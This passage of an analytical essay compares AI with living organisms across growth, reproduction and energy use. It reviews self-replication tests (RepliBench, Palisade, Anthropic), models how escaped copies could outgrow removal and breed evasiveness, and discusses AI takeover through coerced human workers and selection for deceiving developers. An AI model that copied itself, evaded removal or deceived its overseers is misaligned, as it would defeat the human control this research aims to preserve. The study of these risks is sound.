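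Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, replies that a few remaining human tasks would not prevent rapid growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, everyone whose job had disappeared could move to that task, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. Binder may well be right about growth, but such an economy would fail Cotra's survival test because it could double every year and still stop completely if the people doing the remaining task died. Lee's prediction that companies will keep people for the last 1% of the work is therefore compatible with an industrial explosion.

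### What animals show about the speed limit

Machines might multiply faster than any animal with a brain, just as aircraft fly faster than any bird. Forethought treats the doubling times of flies and rats as an upper limit, but these examples of fast breeding don't show that nothing faster is possible. Natural selection favours animals that leave surviving descendants, and an animal may do this by growing tough or caring for its young instead of breeding as fast as it can.

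Fruit flies prove that physical things with brains can double in days, but not that a machine economy can. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) accepts the flies as an existence proof but calls the comparison weak evidence and "prone to reference class tennis". As a reason for caution, Lee notes that despite all our aircraft, nobody can build a machine that matches a bird's energy efficiency and lands on a branch.

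Flies and rats also have an advantage that robots would lack, because they eat fruit and grain, in which plants have already collected the energy and made most of the chemicals they need. A machine economy has to start with rock, air and sunlight. Algae are a closer match, and the fastest double every couple of hours. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* cites duckweed, a tiny floating plant that can double in a day or two, as evidence that nothing in physics forces solar panels to take a year. But duckweed only makes more duckweed, and can't send electricity to a city or make a computer chip. An economy has thousands of different parts that supply one another, so it is more like a forest, which may need decades or centuries to grow back on bare ground even though the bacteria in its soil can double in hours.

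Large animals usually reproduce more slowly than small ones. Across mammals, generation time rises very roughly with the fourth root of body weight, so an animal 10,000 times as heavy takes about ten times as long. Some of the reasons also apply to machines. Small things have more surface for their weight, so they can take in materials faster, and small moving parts have less far to travel. An engineer commenting on Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that most industrial processes run five times faster on machines one-fifth the size, although ovens and electric motors are exceptions. He calculates that a miniature machine shop could double in about five weeks, and that its descendants could then build full-sized machines. But smaller equipment would not reduce the energy needed to smelt a kilogram of aluminium.

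Other reasons for slow breeding apply less to machines. A calf has to grow in one piece inside its mother, whereas factories can make a robot's arms, motors and battery at the same time in different places. A young animal must also learn, while a new robot can receive a copy of software that can already do the job.

The delay before a newcomer can produce anything affects animals and machines alike. An elephant carries a calf for nearly two years, and the calf then needs about another decade before it can breed. A factory contributes nothing while robots are still building it. In Part 3, Binder models this with one industry whose equipment could grow at rate a if it started work immediately. With a delay of τ years, its growth rate g satisfies

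g = a × e^(−gτ)

Suppose a is 1 per year and the delay is one year. The industry then doubles about every 15 months, compared with every eight months if there were no delay. If better AI makes the equipment ten times as productive but the delay stays the same, the doubling time falls only to about five months. With no delay, it would fall to 25 days.

Complex products therefore probably do slow machines down, mostly because each step in a long supply chain adds waiting time and less because of the products' size. The biological examples are good reason not to dismiss a doubling time of weeks as physically impossible, but they are poor evidence that the first automated economy would come near it. Binder's estimates of about a year are a better guide to how fast that economy would double, because they use the materials and delays of real industries.

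### Harm and power without self-sufficiency

An AI system could kill a great many people without being self-sufficient. Cotra's argument that AIs would need to be able to support themselves before they wiped out humanity applies to AIs that aim to outlive us. A system that made a terrible mistake, followed a murderous person's orders or had no goal of surviving could help cause a catastrophe and then shut down when the power failed.

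Cotra says that AI systems might take over the world and stay in control while still depending on humans for important physical work. Lee, who is much more sceptical about robots, thinks AI could in theory run a whole society through people who wear cameras and take instructions through earpieces, though he hopes they would refuse. He expects this to become possible a decade or more before robots can replace those people. An AI would find it hard to coerce tens of millions of workers, but Cotra notes that it might manage with threats or willing helpers if a few thousand were enough.

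Most living things would also fail a test of whether they could survive without other species. People would starve without plants, many of which need insects to reproduce, and wolves would starve without prey. Depending on a species doesn't by itself give that species any control. Farmers depend on wheat, for example, but wheat has no control over them. The engineers who keep a data centre running can have some control over an AI that depends on them, because they can stop work, but only if they know what the AI is doing and it doesn't control their food, pay or safety.

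## Reproduction: copying, variation and who does the selecting

Every living thing comes from an unbroken line of ancestors that reproduced, so there is good reason to ask how well AI reproduces when comparing it with all life. People already make many copies of AI models, but a model usually gets onto a new computer because a person put it there, whereas a bacterium divides without help. Wheat is in between, since farmers choose and sow the seed, yet biologists count each new plant as offspring. Who makes the copies and who decides which of them spread both matter for judging risk.

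### What counts as reproduction

The geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced evolution by natural selection to three conditions: individuals differ from one another, some kinds leave more offspring than others, and the offspring inherit the features that made the difference. Fires multiply but don't meet the third condition, because a fire that began with a match burns just like one that began with lightning. *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, applies the three conditions to AI. None of the conditions requires DNA, so a population of programs can meet them as well as a population of mice can.

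AI models meet all three conditions when people copy and modify them. Some developers publish a model's parameters, and anyone can download the model and train it further on their own examples. The new versions differ, each keeps most of what its parent had learned, and some attract far more users than others. People also merge two versions into one, much as sex combines the genes of two parents. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add that prompts, memories, tools and code can pass from one AI agent to another, so an agent's successors may inherit a behaviour even if nobody retrains the model.

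Boudry and Friederich follow the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith in treating Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree, and by that standard AI is an odd case. When a cell copies its DNA, it first gets about one letter in 100,000 wrong. Repairs then remove at least 99% of those errors, and the few that remain supply new variation. A computer normally copies a file exactly, so new variants appear only when a person or a program changes something. Most computer viruses copy themselves unchanged, so they spread but hardly evolve. AI developers also borrow ideas from their rivals, as bacteria pick up genes from unrelated bacteria, and Boudry and Friederich think natural selection is weaker when improvements pass between separate lineages.

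The biggest difference is that people control the copying. OpenAI's staff built GPT-5 and chose to release it, whereas in biological reproduction GPT-4 would have made slightly different copies of itself that then competed. With autonomous replication, an AI system would make working copies of itself on other computers without human help, so its developers would no longer decide whether it was copied.

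### The successor threshold

A population of self-copying programs grows only if each copy leaves, on average, more than one working successor before it stops running. Epidemiologists apply the same rule to infections. One way to write the average is

R = n × p × w

where n is the number of attempts a copy makes before somebody shuts it down, p is the chance that an attempt starts a new copy, and w is the share of new copies that work well enough to make attempts of their own. Suppose n is 10, p is 20% and w is 50%. Then R is 1, and the population stays the same size. The table starts with 1,000 copies and changes only the number of attempts.

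| Attempts per copy | R | Copies after ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.8 | about 110 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| 12 | 1.2 | about 6,200 |

The program is equally capable in every row, and only the speed at which people remove it differs. A laboratory therefore can't tell whether a population of copies would grow or die out just from how often a model succeeds in copying itself.

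Defenders don't have to catch every copy. If R is 4, removing three-quarters of the copies before they make any attempts reduces R to 1. A single escaped copy's line may also die out by chance. With an R of 1.2, this would happen about 69% of the time if successors appeared independently and at random. A growing population will also slow down when it runs out of suitable computers.

### Tests of self-copying

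Testers began by measuring the steps of self-replication separately. *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, covers four steps: obtaining resources, getting a model's parameters out of the computers that hold them, starting a copy elsewhere, and keeping it running for a long time. Five leading models were tested on 86 tasks in 20 groups. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 15 groups, or 9 when only the hardest version of each was used. Passing meant having a better than even chance of at least one success in ten tries, which requires a success rate of only about 7% per try. The models had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last, and Black and colleagues concluded that none of them was yet a credible threat.

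A model that can do most of the steps needed to copy itself may still be far from doing them all in a row. If copying takes four steps and the model succeeds at each one half the time, it completes 6% of its attempts. If it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it completes 66%, so its chance of copying itself rises about tenfold while the reliability of each step less than doubles.

Researchers at Fudan University tested self-copying directly. In their first study, in December 2024, an AI system built on a Llama model made a separate, running copy of itself in 50% of trials, and one built on a Qwen model did so in 90%. In a second study, in 2025, 11 of 32 systems succeeded. These systems already had access to their own files and did not have to pay for a computer or pass an identity check, so the high scores don't contradict the institute's more cautious conclusion.

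In 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, added the task of breaking into another computer on a test network with deliberate security flaws. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* explains that Claude and GPT models can't access their own parameters, so the researchers had them install a Qwen model instead.

| Model making the copy | Model it copied | Success rate |
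|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen | about 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 6–19% |

The 81% shows how good Claude Opus 4.6 is at this kind of work, but it isn't a rate of reproduction, because Opus left behind a Qwen model rather than a copy of itself. The next generation would have to rely on the Qwen model's abilities. At a success rate of 33%, a copy needs just over three attempts on average to leave one successor, and at 6% it needs about 17.

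Palisade also told the agents to copy themselves, so the experiment measured capability and not whether a model would try this unasked. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared many of the test environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring. Experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* say that a large model takes up hundreds of gigabytes, and that moving that much data around a monitored network would probably attract attention.

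Anthropic's study of 12 October 2026 addressed the problem of size by examining small models and cheap, poorly secured devices such as television boxes and smart ovens. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests that left out some of the security steps. Anthropic predicted that small models would reach that level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate.

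Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that Anthropic expects such a population to double about once a day at first. That is slower than bacteria but faster than fruit flies. Copies could also learn from notes left by earlier copies. In one test, the success rate of a small Qwen model rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation of notes. If those were the odds of producing a fully working copy, and each copy had two attempts, R, the average number of working copies each one makes, would rise from 0.9 to about 1.7, enough to turn a shrinking population into a growing one. Biologists call the inheritance of what a parent learned Lamarckian, and it rarely happens through genes but is common in human families.

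Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told reporters that running a small model on cheap televisions was not a security crisis and that the paper had "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Geo News (2026) also quotes Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. She thought it reasonable to consider the possibility but warned against treating it as a prediction, because nobody yet knows how likely it is.

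Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who has studied self-spreading programs since the early 2000s, expects self-replicating models to appear. But in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* he calls the term "somewhat of a misnomer" for what Anthropic tested, partly because the researchers split a model across several devices. A model spread over ten television boxes has to capture ten more to copy itself, and it may stop working if somebody unplugs one of them.

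Martin is right that these results don't amount to an emergency. Palisade and Anthropic both used artificial networks without real owners who might notice an intruder, so neither measured how many attempts a copy would get. Palisade's public outbreak simulator doesn't measure this either, because it assumes that agents would spread as well in the real world as they did in the tests. The experiments do show that agents' lack of skill is becoming a weaker safeguard, so containment depends more on finding and removing the copies.

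### Breeders and ecosystems

A growing population of identical copies could do damage but would not evolve. In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warn about AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They describe two ways this could happen. In the breeder scenario, people set the standard of success and control reproduction, as a farmer does with cows. In the ecosystem scenario, nobody sets a standard, and the variants that spread best become common, as weeds do.

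Programmers have bred solutions to problems since the 1960s. A genetic algorithm produces many candidate solutions, keeps the ones that score best, changes or combines them, and repeats. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* contrasts such methods with Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Nobody specified what Tierra's programs should become, and parasites appeared among them, followed by parasites of the parasites. The researchers kept Tierra inside a closed system.

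Copying and choosing can also come apart. *Real-World Robot Evolution* sorts evolving robots by whether people help with each. The examples here are invented.

| | People choose the winners | Nobody chooses |
|---|---|---|
| **People build the copies** | Engineers rebuild the designs they like best | Engineers rebuild whichever robots last longest in the field |
| **Robots build the copies** | An automatic factory makes only approved designs | Robots build their own successors and compete for parts |

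Müller and colleagues think AI research is moving towards the ecosystem scenario. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which programming agents rewrite their own code and an archive keeps promising versions as parents for the next round. Boudry answers that agents enter the archive mainly by passing programming tests that people chose. He seems to be right about this system. It belongs in the table's lower left cell because the agents do much of the work of reproduction while people still decide what counts as success.

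People might lose control of AI even if they are the ones breeding it. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains why Müller and colleagues expect AI to differ from crops and livestock. Farmers have bred cows for milk and wheat for bigger grains, and neither trait helps the organism escape. AI developers breed for cognitive ability, which has allowed people to control other species. Each improvement may therefore make the next generation better at deceiving its breeders. The biologists add that manipulation doesn't require great intelligence, since the rabies virus manipulates the behaviour of mammals without having a brain.

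Boudry's counterexample is chess programs, which programmers have selected for skill for decades. The programs now beat every grandmaster but are no harder to switch off than before. This is good evidence that skill doesn't automatically bring a wish to escape. It is weaker evidence about the ability to escape, because a chess program only chooses chess moves. Developers now select AI agents for writing software and getting around obstacles on real computers, and those skills would help an agent that had some reason to avoid its owners' control.

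### How removal can breed resistance

If AI did begin to spread on its own, attempts to remove it could make later generations harder to remove. Müller and colleagues compare this to bacteria evolving resistance to antibiotics. Suppose a population has 990 ordinary copies and 10 evasive ones. Each round, defenders remove 90% of the ordinary copies and 20% of the evasive ones, and each survivor is replaced by ten copies of the same kind. After three rounds, there are still 990 ordinary copies, but the number of evasive ones has grown to 5,120.

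| Round | Ordinary copies | Evasive copies | Evasive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 990 | 10 | 1% |
| 1 | 990 | 80 | 7% |
| 2 | 990 | 640 | 39% |
| 3 | 990 | 5,120 | 84% |

Removal is still worthwhile, because without it the population would have reached a million by the third round instead of about 6,100. The example also assumes that some copies are evasive and pass this trait on. If every copy were identical, defenders who found a reliable way to remove one could remove them all. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller and colleagues want complete, centralised human control over AI reproduction for this reason, though that would be hard to arrange for models that anyone can already download.

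Boudry also thinks that AI that had "gone feral" would be hard to stamp out, but he expects an arms race, not the end of the world. Computer viruses have competed with antivirus software for decades without a lasting victory for either side, and obedient AI could help hunt down feral AI. The precedent is useful, although computer viruses have mostly depended on human programmers for new techniques. A program that could invent its own would give defenders less time between versions.

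### Does selection make AI selfish?

Dan Hendrycks, who later led the work on the ten-part definition of AGI, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that harmful selection can begin before any AI escapes. As Boudry and Friederich summarise his reasoning, AI systems in a competitive market already meet Lewontin's conditions, and natural selection usually produces selfish creatures. It produces kindness only in special circumstances, such as between relatives or between animals that can return favours, and Hendrycks doubts that these would hold between people and much more capable machines. He expects competing companies and armies to adopt the most effective AI and let it make more and more decisions, and he expects the winning systems to be ones that deceive people and seek power.

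"Selfish" here describes behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others. A cuckoo that lays its eggs in another bird's nest is selfish in this sense, regardless of what it thinks or feels.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding also meets the conditions, since dogs vary, their puppies inherit the differences, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by not letting aggressive ones reproduce. Selection tends to produce selfishness when it is blind, meaning that no one with foresight does the selecting. Hendrycks shows that AI undergoes selection in a broad sense that includes breeding, but he then predicts the selfishness that blind selection tends to produce.

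Human control of reproduction became the defining feature of domestication in the nineteenth century, according to *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection”*. Boudry and Friederich use the same criterion. By that criterion, house cats are only partly domesticated because most of them choose their own mates, while today's AI is domesticated because people decide which models to develop, release and withdraw. Domesticated AI can still be dangerous, since an army could breed AI to kill, just as people have bred dogs to fight. Boudry and Friederich claim that such an AI would be dangerous because somebody wanted it to be.

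Market competition is the hardest case for Boudry and Friederich, since it can produce results that no company intended. They reply that competition has sometimes made dangerous technology safer. Passengers avoid airlines that crash, and regulators and courts punish careless ones. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. But an air crash is public, and investigators can usually find its cause. As Boudry and Friederich admit, AI has a much wider range of uses than aircraft and engineers understand it less well, so a customer may not find out that a model has behaved badly.

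Müller and colleagues also object that hobbyists, criminals and social media companies all select AI for their own purposes, so nobody is in charge of the breeding. Boudry replies that nobody was in charge of breeding medieval dogs and crops either. Thousands of people chose for their own reasons, and the lines developed in many directions instead of all becoming selfish. This answers the claim that decentralised breeding amounts to blind evolution, but an AI that a criminal bred for fraud would still harm its victims.

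A breeder can also select for something by mistake. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) points out that developers of increasingly complex AI have to judge it by its behaviour, which makes rare disasters easy to miss. If a model does something catastrophic once in every 100,000 uses, 10,000 tests have about a 90% chance of never showing it, while a million uses would produce about ten cases. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* replies that dog breeders managed well without knowing anything about genes. They did, but a developer who misjudges a model may have released it to millions of people, whereas a breeder's misjudgment was limited to one dog.

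Müller and colleagues want regulators to prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible, without waiting for proof. Boudry objects that such caution also harms people, as when fear of nuclear power kept coal stations open. But both sides support a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, so their dispute affects how urgent that policy seems more than the policy itself.

### What would count as evidence

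Hendrycks's view would gain support if a harmful trait spread across generations of models, despite developers' efforts to remove it, because models with the trait sold better or passed more tests. Flattery may be a mild example. Boudry considers it a sign of domestication, since it comes from pressure to please customers. But if a developer wants honest answers and gets flattery because users rate it more highly, the developer has bred the trait by accident. Darwin called a related process in farming unconscious selection.

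Evidence for the ecosystem scenario would be copies that ran on other people's computers for months, left more than one successor each, and became harder to remove with the same methods. A brief outbreak of identical copies wouldn't be enough. Müller and colleagues reply that AI has already copied itself without an explicit request, citing the second Fudan study, and that models have made unauthorised copies by exploiting security flaws. They acknowledge that these abilities did not come from evolution, but argue that they could allow it to start.

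Boudry and Friederich's view would gain support if models kept becoming more capable while remaining just as easy to correct and shut down. The evidence would have to come from tests that developers had not used to choose between models, because selecting on a test can produce models that are good at the test. Their view would also gain support if escaped copies died out, or spread unchanged until somebody removed them.

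Rana and Singh propose records that would make such evidence easier to collect. Developers would log each powerful agent's ancestry, including its prompts, memories, tools and merged models, much as breeders keep pedigrees. To answer the question "Can this system become a lineage?", inspectors would then check whether the agent can make new copies, pass on its traits, vary, undergo selection and reach outside systems. Domestication better describes the leading models of late 2026, since people still choose which ones to build and run. That description would stop fitting if a population kept its R above 1 without people.

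### Loose talk about evolution

In Pharyngula's *Biology don't care* (2026), the biologist PZ Myers criticises AI advocates who use evolutionary ideas in a "crude, mangled, ignorant way". One common mistake is to treat evolution as a ladder that leads to intelligence, with machines as the next rung. Boudry and Friederich find this mistake in many predictions since Darwin's time. Selection favours whatever reproduces, and that may be something simpler. Tapeworms, for example, have lost the gut their ancestors had.

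The word "deception" causes similar trouble. False eyes on a moth's wings deceive birds, and the genes for them become more common because the moth survives. Boudry argues that a language model's false statement isn't deception in this sense, because the model's future copies don't depend on whether anyone believes the statement. That is fair for a single conversation with a customer, but less convincing during development, when engineers decide which version to keep partly based on each version's answers.

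Robin Hanson defends using words like "descendant" broadly. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, on Overcoming Bias, he says future AIs are literally our descendants because they inherit features of human culture. By his definition, a kicked pebble that sets other pebbles moving also has descendants, though not very valuable ones. Because the definition is so broad, calling AIs our descendants doesn't by itself show that they will resemble us or that we should welcome them.

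Shared mathematics is a firmer basis for comparison than shared words. In *Biology and the evolution of AI tools*, the biologist alexwasburne criticises superficial analogies between biology and economics, but found that some models of competing species are identical to models used in finance. The successor threshold also carries over from germs to programs, because it only requires counting copies. The claim that feral AI would be aggressive is harder to carry over, because it depends on what the copies compete for and what helps them win.

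### What counting copies leaves out

A single system that nobody has copied can be extremely dangerous. One model that helped a terrorist group design a virus, or that controlled a country's missiles, would score zero for reproduction. Bacteria would score far higher than any AI, since they out-reproduce every animal without planning anything. Programs also need little intelligence to spread well. In 2016 criminals used Mirai, a simple program that had infected cameras and routers, in an attack that knocked PayPal, Reddit and other sites offline for many users.

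The number of copies is also a poor measure of how well people can control a model. A company can start thousands of copies and stop them all the same day, but no one may be able to stop a dozen copies running on strangers' computers.

Counting generations can also mislead, because an AI system that designed its own successor could produce a large change in a single generation. Boudry thinks that evolution in the wild might give AI an instinct for self-preservation after millions of rounds of selection. At one generation a day, a million rounds would take more than 2,700 years. That timetable suits random mutations, most of which are useless or harmful. A system that understood its own code could instead plan changes, test them and keep the ones that worked, as engineers do with aircraft. Boudry and Friederich argue that such a process would not be blind, so it would not favour selfishness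 just because it was a form of evolution. Whether the changes were for better or worse would depend on what the designer wanted.

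## Energy and computation: brains, bodies and the biosphere against data centres

Every copy of an AI model needs electricity, just as every animal needs food, so energy is one of the few things we can measure in the same unit for a bacterium, a person and a data centre. That unit is the joule. Power is the rate of using energy, and its unit is the watt, which is one joule per second. Electricity companies charge by the kilowatt-hour, the energy a 1,000-watt heater uses in an hour.

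These comparisons often mix up three quantities. Power is how fast a system uses energy. Energy per task is how much energy it uses to finish one job. Total computation is the number of elementary steps it carries out, such as multiplications in a chip or signals in a nerve cell.

The table compares a person, an elephant and an Nvidia H100, an AI chip that went on sale in 2022. The elephant's wattage is an estimate based on the rule of thumb that a mammal's energy use rises with about the three-quarter power of its weight. People have about 86 billion neurons and elephants about 257 billion. The table assumes that each neuron performs 1,000 steps per second, as does *Computational capacity of life in relation to the universe* (Kurian, 2025). The last column assumes that the person spends ten minutes on the answer.

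| | Power | Steps per second | Energy to write a short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 100 W | 9 × 10^13 | 17 watt-hours |
| Elephant | 2,000 W | 3 × 10^14 | Cannot write one |
| AI chip | 700 W | 10^15 | about 0.3 watt-hours |

The elephant uses the most power, followed by the chip. The chip does the most computation, followed by the elephant, and uses the least energy to write an answer, followed by the person. The computation ranking depends on what counts as a step. A brain has thousands of connections for every neuron, and counting connections instead of neurons could put the chip last.

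### Altman's comparison

At an event in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, an interviewer asked Sam Altman about the electricity AI needs. "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," he replied, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*. Altman cited 20 years of food and the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived. He thought it was fair to compare the energy a person and an already trained model use to answer the same question, and that AI had probably caught up on that measure.

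A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in 20 years. The whole body runs on about 100 watts and uses about 17,500 kilowatt-hours over the same period. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, took 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s. At 700 watts each, the chips alone used up to 21.6 million kilowatt-hours, about as much as the bodies of 1,200 people use in their first 20 years.

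Training newer models can take far more energy. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had 0.3 gigawatts (300 million watts) of capacity running in April 2026. Training a model with that whole capacity for 100 days would use 720 million kilowatt-hours, as much energy as the bodies of 41,000 people use in their first 20 years.

Answering a question takes very little energy by comparison. *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* (Adolf, 2026) collects three estimates for an ordinary text answer: 0.34 watt-hours from Altman, 0.24 from Google and about 0.3 from Epoch AI. Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* also finds that estimates have converged around 0.3, though she thinks companies should publish more. A brain uses 0.34 watt-hours in a minute, and a body uses it in 12 seconds. Altman is therefore right about short text answers if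 the chatbot's answer is as good as the person's.

He may be wrong about longer work. His figure dates from June 2025, before GPT-5, and the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that video, reasoning and agent tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as simple text. An agent that used 340 watt-hours on a job would use about as much energy as a human body does in three and a half hours. That is less than a person would use if the job took them all day, but more than they would use if it took an hour.

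TweakTown's *OpenAI boss says AI is energy efficient* accuses Altman of counting a person's whole upbringing but leaving out the model's training. His words are ambiguous, but including both changes the comparison little. If the model that took 720 million kilowatt-hours to train answers two billion questions a day for a year, training adds about 1 watt-hour to each answer, for a total of 1.3 watt-hours. If the person works 72,000 hours in a lifetime, growing up adds about 40 watt-hours to a ten-minute answer, for a total of 57. The model would use more energy per answer than the person only if it were replaced before answering about 13 billion questions, which is less than a week's use at that rate.

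The comparison is much weaker as a reply to worries about electricity demand. A person who asks a chatbot a question still uses energy while it answers, so the chatbot's energy use is added to the person's. Altman accepted that AI's total consumption is a fair concern and called for more nuclear, wind and solar power. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* reports criticism from industry leaders as well as environmentalists. TweakTown also complains that the comparison makes people sound as if they exist only to complete tasks. Parents don't raise children in order to have questions answered, so attributing all the energy used in childhood to a person's later office work is arbitrary.

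### How much to include

A growing child also uses energy through farms, schools, heating and transport. Hoehler, Mankel and colleagues estimate in *The Metabolic Rate of the Biosphere and its Components* that humanity's technology uses 17 times as much energy as human bodies do. Adding an average share of that energy raises the total for a person's first 20 years from 17,500 to 315,000 kilowatt-hours.

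The model's energy total is also incomplete. It leaves out the servers, networks and cooling that the chips need, which Epoch AI accounts for by multiplying the chips' own power by 2.5. That would raise Llama's total to 54 million kilowatt-hours. Making the chips, building the data centre and running failed experiments would add more.

Evolution is the largest item by far. If 100 billion people lived for an average of 30 years at 100 watts, their bodies used about 2.6 × 10^15 kilowatt-hours, nearly four million times as much as the large model's training. But that model learned to write from text that some of those people wrote, so if their lives count towards the energy used to produce Altman, they also count towards the energy used to produce ChatGPT.

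| What the comparison includes | One person (kWh) | One large model (kWh) | Model's cost in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain only | 3,500 | 720 million | 206,000 |
| Whole body | 17,500 | 720 million | 41,000 |
| Body and a share of technology | 315,000 | 720 million | 2,300 |
| All of the above and everyone who ever lived | 2.6 × 10^15 | 2.6 × 10^15 | 1 |

The last row makes a person and a model appear to require equal energy only because both totals include the enormous amount used by human evolution. The additional energy is the useful figure for someone deciding whether to train another model, since nobody has to repeat human evolution.

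### The physical minimum

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least energy that it takes to erase one bit of information. A bit can be 0 or 1. Erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it was before, so two possible states become one. The laws of thermodynamics don't allow that loss of disorder to go uncompensated, so the surroundings must gain at least a matching amount of disorder, as heat:

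E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, the minimum is about 3 × 10^−21 joules per bit, so a 20-watt brain could erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. The limit applies to erasing information, so a computation that erased nothing could in principle use less energy.

Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues (2017), in *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells*, calculated how close living cells come to the thermodynamic minimum energy for computation. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, reads a genetic message and joins amino acids in the order it specifies. Picking the right one of 20 kinds of amino acid takes at least kT ln 20, or 1.24 × 10^−20 joules. The ribosome uses four molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, which release 3.17 × 10^−19 joules, about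 26 times the minimum. Copying DNA requires choosing among only four letters, but it uses 12 molecules of ATP per letter, or 165 times the minimum for that choice.

| Process | Times the minimum |
|---|---|
| Adding an amino acid to a protein | 26 |
| Copying a letter of DNA | 165 |
| A signal between neurons | 100,000 to 100 million |
| A bit operation in a leading supercomputer of 2017 | about 180 million |

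Kempes and colleagues describe the supercomputer as seven orders of magnitude above the minimum, but the energies they give make it more than eight.

Larger cells use energy more efficiently, but only up to a point. The smallest bacteria use over ten times as much energy per useful amino acid as the largest, because most of the protein they make replaces damaged proteins. Large bacteria, yeast and mammalian cells all come close to the ribosome's figure of 26, so a human cell would rank level with a yeast cell on this measure. Copying a letter of DNA, by contrast, takes the same energy in every cell, but genes make up a smaller share of larger genomes, so organisms with large genomes use more energy per gene copied.

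An H100 uses about 7 × 10^−13 joules for each operation on 16-bit numbers, or 240 million times the minimum for one bit. This ratio overstates the chip's inefficiency, because a single multiplication involves hundreds of smaller logical steps. If a multiplication takes 500 steps, each uses about half a million times the minimum, which is within the range for signals between neurons but far less efficient than a ribosome.

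Engineers evidently have much room to improve chips before they reach physical limits. But a ribosome only copies an existing message, so its efficiency doesn't show that a cell could multiply two numbers using as little energy, let alone hold a conversation. Kempes and colleagues also warn that their results don't prove that natural selection favoured cells for thermodynamic efficiency, since other chemical processes that do the same job might be about as efficient.

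### Forecasts from brains

Some forecasters have used the amount of computation in animal brains to predict when AI would match them. In the 1990s Hans Moravec estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to detect edges and movement as well as a human retina does. The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large as the retina's nerve tissue, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take 10^14 instructions per second.

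In his book *Robot* (1999), Hans Moravec expected robots with the computing power of a lizard's brain in about 2010, a mouse's in 2020, a monkey's in 2030 and a human's in 2040. Each generation would have abilities to match, and reasoning would come last.

Moravec's hardware forecast was good, if a little cautious. An H100 does about ten times as many operations per second as he thought a human brain needed, although the two kinds of operation aren't quite the same. He was wrong about the order of abilities, since language models can now reason through difficult mathematics while robots still lack a mouse's skill at getting around an unfamiliar house. Computing power made these abilities possible, but developers had far more text than records of robot movement to train models on, and Moravec's ladder didn't account for the supply of training data.

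Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, written for the funder now called Coefficient Giving, estimated how much computation it would take to train AI that could transform the economy. She based the amounts on several reference points from biology and estimated when someone could afford each one. The lifetime anchor is the computation a human brain performs while growing up, which is 10^24 operations at 10^15 per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years. The evolution anchor is the computation performed by all animal nervous systems since neurons first appeared, about 10^41 operations.

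The second number is 10^17 times the first. Going from one to the other would take 17 years if the computation available for training grew tenfold every year, or 113 years if it doubled every two years. Cotra gave most of her weight to anchors between these extremes, which she based on the size of neural networks. Her median date was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

Developers had passed the lifetime anchor's raw figure by 2023, when outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 operations. GPT-4 did not transform the economy, so that anchor was too low for the methods of the time. The evolution anchor now looks far too high, because models trained with a tiny fraction of 10^41 operations can do software tasks that take people days. The median of 2050 also looks late. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two or three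 years. Halving every two and a half years reduces the requirement 16-fold over ten years, while the threefold yearly gain that Genewein and colleagues estimate reduces it 59,000-fold.

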